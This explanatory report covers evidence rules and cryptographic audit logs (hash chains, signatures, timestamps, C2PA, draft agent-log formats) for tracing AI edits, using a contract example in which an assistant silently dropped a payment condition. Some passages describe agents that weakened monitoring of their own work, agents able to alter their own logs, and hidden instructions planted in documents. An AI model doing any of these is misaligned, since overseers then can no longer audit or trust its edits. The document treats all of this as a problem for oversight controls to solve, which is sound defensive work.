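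The same committee has a separate working draft, Rule 901(c), for claims that generative AI fabricated a piece of evidence. The challenger would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The other side would then have to convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 normally requires.

The draft covers text as well as images and recordings, so it could apply to a forged contract. It less clearly covers a real contract in which an AI assistant accidentally changed one clause.

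The committee doubts that courts need the rule yet. Only 15 of the 931 judges who answered a survey in early 2026 had seen someone challenge a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, according to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026). The survey couldn't count fakes that nobody noticed.

Brinsa also lists facts that the committee's adviser thinks could support a challenge, including missing metadata, a missing original file and known use of generative AI. Judges should be careful with these, because law firms routinely strip metadata before sending a contract, and by late 2026 many contract drafters will have used AI.

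Ontario is also drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the text was due in November.

### Who or what changed the payment clause?

In the dispute over the supply contract, the lawyers should first find out which version the parties signed. A copy held by an independent signing service would be the best evidence. They can then trace when the invoice condition disappeared. This is the evidence to look for, roughly from strongest to weakest:

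| Evidence | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the edit, with the prompt, user account, and old and new wording | The assistant removed the condition while carrying out Reyes's request | Whether Reyes noticed |
| Saved versions in the document system | When the condition disappeared, and whose account saved the change | Whether a person or software made the edit |
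| Drafts attached to emails, from both sides' servers | Which side first sent a draft without the condition | Who on that side removed it |
| The AI chat alone | What Reyes asked for and what the assistant returned | Whether anyone put that text in the contract |
| Name on a tracked change | Which name Word stored with the edit | Whether the name is right; untracked edits have none |
| Testimony | What people remember and intended | Whether their memory is accurate and honest |
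| An AI's opinion about who wrote the clause | Very little | Almost everything |

Suppose a version saved at 13:58 on 12 November contains the invoice condition. At 14:03 the log records the prompt "tidy this clause" from Reyes's account, and then an edit replacing "receiving a compliant invoice" with "delivery". Reyes then switches on Track Changes, and at 14:07 the file records the change from 30 days to 14. Together, these records would leave little doubt that the assistant removed the condition, provided the clocks on the two systems agree.

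The customer should still check the supplier's log against the emailed drafts. The supplier might be able to alter its own log, but it can't easily alter an attachment on the customer's server. If the last draft sent before 12 November contains the condition and the next one doesn't, the emails support the log.

Testimony that hurts the witness's own side can deserve more weight than its place in the table suggests. If Reyes admits to asking for a tidier clause and not rereading it, the court has good reason to believe that account. It has less reason to believe a convenient claim that the software must have made the change.

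If the log and the chat are gone, the emails may still prove that the condition disappeared on the supplier's side. They can't show whether Reyes removed it deliberately or the assistant dropped it by accident. The difference matters if the customer alleges fraud, and the prompt that could have shown which happened may have been kept for only 30 days.

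## Hashes, signatures and edit logs: controls that make AI edits auditable

In the dispute over the supply contract, the log of the assistant's edits would be the best evidence of what it did. But the supplier runs that log and has a reason to alter it. Cryptography can let the customer detect changes to the log, though it can't prevent them. Most of the tools for this are decades old, and each proves something quite narrow.

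### A stored original and its hash

The simplest control is to save a copy of a document before an AI edits it and compute the copy's hash value. SHA-256, a widely used hashing method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value, which software usually displays as 64 characters. Nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same value.

Suppose Dana Reyes saves the contract at 13:58, before asking the assistant to tidy the payment clause, and emails the saved file's hash to the customer's lawyer. Months later, either side can hash a file and compare the result to check whether it is the one Reyes saved. If the hash were stored only on the supplier's drive, someone could replace both the file and the hash.

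For AI edits, the saved copy is more useful than its hash. The hash can show that something changed, but not what changed or who changed it. A comparison program needs the copy to find the missing invoice condition.

### Signatures: who

A digital signature is computed from the file being signed, unlike a typed name or a picture of handwriting. Reyes has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone can have. When Reyes signs the contract, software computes its hash and uses the private key to turn that hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to this exact file. A company that verifies identities issues a certificate connecting the public key to Reyes.

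If someone changes a single digit after signing, the signature check fails. If it succeeds, someone with access to Reyes's private key signed this file, probably Reyes. But if the key is on Reyes's laptop and an AI agent works under Reyes's account, the agent may be able to sign too. Signing should require something the agent can't supply, such as a touch on a physical security key. Even then, the signature doesn't show that Reyes read the contract.

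An assistant can also have its own key. Its signature would distinguish its edits from Reyes's, which Word's single author field can't reliably do.

### Timestamps: when

Any time recorded in a signed file usually comes from the signer's own computer, and the signer can change the clock. A trusted timestamp comes from an outside service. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), known as RFC 3161, sets out the standard way to request one. The user's software sends the file's hash to a time-stamping authority, which adds the time, signs the hash and time together, and sends back the result. The authority never receives the file, so a hospital can timestamp a clinical note without disclosing it.

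The timestamp proves that the file existed by that time. If the supplier forges a contract in January, it can't get an honest authority to backdate it to November. But the file could be much older than its timestamp, and it might not be the only version. The supplier could timestamp two contracts on 12 November, one with the invoice condition and one without, and later produce whichever suited it. Ruling this out requires a log that lists every version.

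### A log in which each entry depends on the last

In a hash chain, software computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

h(n) = H(entry n, h(n − 1))

H is the hash function, and the first entry uses a fixed starting value. Here is a three-entry log of the edits to the payment clause, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Time | What happened | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
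|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13:58 | Reyes saves the clause with the invoice condition | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:03 | The assistant replaces "receiving a compliant invoice" with "delivery" | 7c1e | b90d |
| 3 | 14:07 | Reyes changes 30 days to 14 | b90d | 42fa |

Suppose a manager at the supplier wants to hide the 14:03 edit and rewrites entry 2 as "The assistant corrects a comma". Anyone who recomputes the entry's hash gets, say, 5d33 instead of b90d. If the manager replaces b90d with 5d33, entry 2 looks fine, but entry 3 still contains b90d as the previous hash. If the manager corrects that too, the hash of entry 3 changes from 42fa to, say, e80b.

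After that third change, the whole log is consistent again. A computer can recalculate even a very long chain quickly, so the chain alone doesn't protect against whoever operates it. Someone else needs a copy of the original final hash, 42fa. The supplier could email the latest hash to the customer every evening, publish it, or have a time-stamping authority sign it. The rewritten log ends in e80b, so the customer would know that something had changed.

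This still leaves some gaps. The supplier can rewrite a day's entries until that evening's email goes out. It could also keep two logs and give the customer a hash from one and an auditor a hash from the other. The customer and auditor would discover this only by comparing hashes. A chain also can't reveal an edit that nobody logged.

### Proving one entry among a million

A hash chain is awkward when an outsider needs to check only one entry. If the customer has the latest hash of a million-entry log, the supplier can prove that entry 2 is in the log only by handing over every later entry, including edits to other customers' contracts.

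A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, whose hashes are a, b, c and d, the tree looks like this:

```
              root = H(p, q)
            /                \
     p = H(a, b)          q = H(c, d)
      /      \             /      \
     a        b           c        d
```

Suppose the customer already has the root. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the supplier gives the customer that entry and two hashes, a and q. The customer computes b from the entry, then p from a and b, then the root from p and q. If the result matches the customer's root, the entry was in the log when the supplier released that root.

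Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A proof for one entry among a million (about 2^20) therefore takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The proof doesn't let the customer read anyone else's entries.

Certificate Transparency, the public log system for website certificates, uses Merkle trees in this way. Its logs can also prove that today's version contains everything in yesterday's. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), a proposed format for AI agent logs, uses a plain chain and describes it as a simplified variant of those logs. A chain is reasonable for a single editing session, but a tree would be better for a hospital or law firm with millions of entries.

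### What an entry should contain

Cryptography can preserve a useless log perfectly. An entry that records only "document edited, 14:03" will still be of little help in ten years. For the edit that removed the invoice condition, a good entry would look something like this:

```
Time:           2026-11-12 14:03:11 UTC
Document:       supply contract, version 6 to version 7
Person:         Dana Reyes, signed in with a company account
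Agent:          contract assistant, installation 12
Model:          exact version and settings
Instruction:    "tidy this clause"
Sources:        payment clause; no other files
Text before:    The Customer shall pay within 30 days of
                receiving a compliant invoice.
Text after:     The Customer shall pay within 30 days of delivery.
Approver:       none (edit applied automatically)
Previous hash:  7c1e
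```

The person and the agent need separate fields because Reyes gave the instruction but the assistant chose the words. The model field needs an exact version because a vendor can replace the model without changing the product name. If the vendor later finds that one version tends to drop conditions, the firm can search for every clause that version edited. The text itself must also be saved, because rerunning the prompt may produce something different.

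The list of sources should include the hash of each file the assistant read. If the other side's draft contained a hidden instruction, the hashes would help an investigator find it.

The approver field is the easiest to fill in badly. Approving one edit after seeing it as a redline is quite different from clicking "accept all" on 40 edits, so the entry should record what the approver saw and how many edits they approved at once. It can't record whether the approver read the edits, and no field can show whether Reyes wanted the condition removed.

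### Keeping the log away from the agent

An AI agent that can write to the folder containing its own log can damage the log, even without a motive. An instruction to "clean up old files" might be enough. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work.

The log should therefore be on a separate system, under an account the agent can't use. The agent sends its proposed edit to a small program, which records the old text, makes the change, and records the new text. This lets the agent add entries to the log but not change or delete them. Administrators of the editing tool shouldn't be able to change or delete entries either, or somebody could alter the log through an agent with access to an administrator's account.

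*AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), another proposed format, includes part of this separation. The platform that operates the log signs the entries, so an agent can't forge its own trail. If the company runs the platform, this doesn't protect the log from the company, so the customer in the supply contract dispute would still want a copy of the latest hash.

The evidence fields should hold the text before and after each edit, taken from the file itself and not from the agent's own account. That account is newly generated text and may not mention a condition that the agent deleted. Firms can still keep these accounts elsewhere, since they sometimes help a reviewer.

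### PROV, FHIR, C2PA and the drafts on agent logs

If every vendor invents its own log format, a court or hospital will have to interpret dozens of formats. Several standards could help, although they serve different purposes.

PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, is a general vocabulary for provenance. It describes entities (such as versions of a clause), activities (such as an edit) and agents (people, organisations or software). PROV can express that the assistant, acting on behalf of Reyes, edited version 6 to produce version 7. It doesn't protect that statement from alteration, so a PROV file needs to be signed or stored in a chained log.

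In FHIR, the health-data format, a Provenance record describes how a piece of data came to exist, and an AuditEvent record describes something that happened in a system, including someone looking at a chart. For the note with the invented rash examination, Provenance could list the scribe as the software that drafted the text and the doctor as the person who verified it. AuditEvent could show when the doctor opened the note. A hospital needs both, because Provenance has no entry for a colleague who only read the note, and AuditEvent may not identify where the text came from.

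The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, publishes C2PA, a format that attaches a signed history to a file. According to C2PA (2025), each history must list the actions the signer claims to have performed and contain a hash that ties it to the file. It can also include the earlier version and the prompt. The supply contract's history would list an action labelled "edited", and could include version 6 and the prompt "tidy this clause".

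If a file's C2PA signature is valid, the reader knows who made the claims in its edit history and that nobody has altered them since. C2PA, the group behind the standard, stresses that this doesn't make the claims true. The history can be incomplete, because a program that ignores C2PA can edit the file without recording the change. The file would then no longer match its recorded hash, but readers might not notice the gap if someone later attached a new history.

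| Format | Best suited to | Protection against alteration | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV | Describing how versions, edits, people and software relate | None built in | Mainly research data and scientific software |
| FHIR Provenance | The origin of a piece of health data | Optional signature | Basic use in US health systems; naming an AI as author depends on the hospital and vendor |
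| FHIR AuditEvent | Who viewed or changed health data | Depends on where the system stores it | Varies; many systems keep audit logs in their own formats |
| C2PA | A history that travels with a file | Signature and hash | Established for images; rare in contracts and clinical notes |
| IETF drafts on agent logs | Actions by AI agents | Usually a hash chain and signatures | Proposals, with little sign of use in document editing |

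The drafts were submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless the author posts a new version. The March version of Stone's draft expired on 18 September, and the May version of Hood's expired on 27 November. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), dated 19 August, expires in February. Its "Standards Track" label indicates the author's aim, but the IETF has not adopted it as a standard.

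Sharif's format chains its entries with SHA-256 and makes signatures optional. Its required fields cover the agent's identity, the type of action, the outcome and a level of trust. These suit agents in general, but a contract dispute depends on the wording before and after the edit. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) is closer to what a lawyer might want, because it defines a format for whole conversations with an agent and relates it to various compliance rules.

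Stone packs the log, a signature and a verification program into one archive. This is convenient, but a cautious recipient should use their own verification program, because someone who forged the log could also replace the enclosed program with one that approves everything.

A firm buying an AI editor in late 2026 shouldn't wait for one of these drafts to become the standard. It can ask the vendor to log the fields in the example entry in a documented, exportable format, and convert the logs later if one does.

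### Why copying and pasting loses the history

A clause copied into a chatbot loses its signature, any C2PA data and the rest of its metadata, because the clipboard carries only the text and perhaps its formatting.

C2PA's workaround for plain text is to encode the history in invisible characters that survive copying. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, explain that it uses 256 characters called variation selectors, one for each possible byte value. These normally select between different forms of the preceding character, such as a colour or black-and-white emoji. The scheme breaks the Unicode Standard's rules for variation selectors, although Constable and Hadley accept that it is unlikely to disrupt searching or the display of text.

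Storing the edit history in invisible characters would still be clumsy for contracts. A 5,000-byte history would add 5,000 characters, or roughly 20 kilobytes, to a clause of a dozen words. Many programs remove such characters, and law firms have good reason to remove them because hidden text can contain instructions to an AI. If Reyes copies only part of the document, the selection may not include the history. If it does, the hash in the history won't match the copied text because it was computed from the full document.

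The *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* supports embedding manifests invisibly, as well as in visible blocks in structured text and through links in web pages. For a contract, though, it is better to keep the history outside the text. C2PA's implementation guidance allows a separate store for formats that can't hold the data themselves. This solves the problem of size, but someone who pastes a clause into an email still has to remember where it came from. An editor that logs each paste, with its source when available, would preserve more of the history than any hidden code.

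### AI-text detectors are no substitute

Without a log, AI-text detectors can't show whether the assistant edited the disputed clause. These programs estimate whether an AI wrote a passage by looking for statistical patterns in the wording. OpenAI withdrew its own in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. Later ones do much better on long passages, but the assistant's edit to the payment clause replaced four words with "delivery", and a single word contains no pattern to detect.

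Even a good detector produces many false alarms when unauthorised AI edits are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 clauses contain an unauthorised edit. A detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag about 29 clauses, about 20 of which had no unauthorised edit.

Even a perfect detector couldn't recover the old wording or show who gave the instruction. It could establish that AI wrote the clause, but by late 2026 that is true of many clauses whose authors did nothing wrong.

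### Keeping old signatures valid

Signatures and timestamps become less reliable over time, because certificates expire, often after a few years, and methods that are secure today may become weak. If the supply contract were a 30-year lease, somebody in 2050 might be able to work out Reyes's private key and sign a false lease dated 2026, and the signatures would no longer show which lease was genuine.

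The remedy is to timestamp the record again before the old method fails. In 2030, for example, an archive could ask an authority that uses a stronger method for one new timestamp covering the lease, its signature and its first timestamp. A judge in 2050 could then conclude that the signature already existed in 2030, when nobody could have forged it. The archive repeats this whenever the newest method begins to look weak.

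Renewal has to happen before anyone can forge the old signature. After that, a forger could also get a fresh timestamp for a fake, so a new timestamp wouldn't distinguish it from the original. If the hash function is the weak part, the archive also has to hash the documents themselves again, which requires it to have kept them intact. C2PA lets users add timestamps later for the same purpose, as long as the original certificate hasn't expired.

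This problem became less theoretical on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Both said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. Neither named the algorithms, so an archivist can't tell whether the signatures on a particular set of leases are affected. Anthropic's announcement contains no evidence that anyone has forged a signature on a record.

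Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, by the first half of 2027. They say the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards. NIST (2026), which issues those standards, remains confident in them and has urged organisations to switch faster, starting with their most critical systems. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US security agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

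RSA is an old and common signature method, and longer keys make it harder to break. In work published in November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with human cryptographers, reduced the computing time needed to forge one 1,024-bit RSA signature from 1,380 years on a single processor core to 391, according to Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, a Russian news report. The gain came mostly from better code and organisation.

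That attack needs about 4 billion responses from a service that signs data the attacker chooses. At 1,000 requests a second, this would take 46 days, and the attack would be impossible if the owner had already retired the key. It also doesn't work as described if the signing device computes the document's hash itself. The researchers attacked a simulation, not real systems, according to WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026).

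DeepMind's second result matters more for archives because it concerns working out the keys themselves. After a large shared calculation, each additional 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times less work to break, though the first would still take about as much as before. These figures are estimates, since nobody has yet run the method. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, according to *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

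US guidance has long ruled out new signatures with 1,024-bit RSA keys but still allows people to check old ones. An archive that holds contracts with such signatures should therefore renew the signatures soon, although DeepMind's work gives no reason to think existing ones are fake. Hash chains that use SHA-256 don't rely on RSA, so this work doesn't weaken them.

Newer methods can fail too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected, but an archive that had already moved everything to HAWK would have had to switch again. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) sensibly concludes that being able to switch methods matters more than faith in any one of them. An archive's first step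 is to list which method each record relies on.

### Privacy and deletion

Chaining adds to the privacy risks of a complete log because deleting an entry breaks the chain, even when a privacy law or court order requires the deletion.

The usual solution is to store the sensitive text elsewhere and put only its hash in the chain. If the clinic has to delete a patient's prompt, it deletes the stored text and keeps the hash, and the chain can still be verified. The clinic can then no longer read the prompt, but if someone else produces a copy, the clinic can use the hash to check whether it matches the original.

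The hash of a short text can reveal the text. If an entry contains the hash of a payment period, anyone can compute the hashes of "1 day" to "100 days" and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing it prevents this, as long as the random value stays secret. When the clinic deletes the text, it should also delete the random value.

For important records, it is better to keep the text, restrict who can read it, and log each time someone does. Keeping only hashes from the start would be cheaper and more private, but reviewers could not recover the earlier text from them. In the supply contract dispute, a hash of the old clause would be useful only to someone who still had the clause itself.

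### What the controls cost, and how many to use

Storing an edit log costs little. If a firm has 500 employees who each make 50 AI edits a day, 220 days a year, and each log entry takes 4 kilobytes, the log grows by 22 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. One timestamp a day on the root of a Merkle tree would cover all 25,000 of the day's edits, and proving that any one of them was in the tree would take about 15 hashes.

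The expensive part is the work around the log. Someone has to connect it to every editing tool, replace lost keys, control access, check that entries are still arriving, and renew old timestamps. Few organisations need everything:

| Set of controls | What it includes | The supply contract dispute | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | An untouched original, every version sent or received, the prompt, and hashes emailed to the other side | Shows that the condition disappeared between two versions, and probably why | Edits between saved versions; prompts that staff forget to save |
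| Middle | Automatic log on a separate system, with all the fields in the example entry and a daily outside timestamp | Shows the exact edit, the instruction and the lack of an approver | Changes to the log before the daily timestamp; use of someone else's account |
| Full | The middle set, plus separate signing keys for people and agents, an independently run Merkle log and planned renewal | Adds strong evidence about which keys approved the edit, checkable decades later | Whether the approver read it; edits made outside the system |

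A small law firm can adopt the minimal set with a shared folder and email, and would then be better placed than most firms. But the set depends on Reyes remembering to save the original and the prompt even when nothing seems wrong.

The middle set removes that dependence and is probably the best choice for hospitals, police forces and larger firms. They can buy it in stages. Automatic capture of the text before and after each edit should come first, because nobody can reconstruct lost wording. They can add signatures and stronger timestamps to future entries at any time.

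The full set of controls makes sense for records that have to convince a hostile outsider long after everyone involved has left, such as land titles or drug trial results. It can also cause problems. A genuine lease with an expired certificate can look suspicious to a reader who doesn't understand the warning, and a lost key can delay a signing. If the approved editor is so slow that staff paste clauses into a chatbot on their phones, the firm will have no evidence about those edits.
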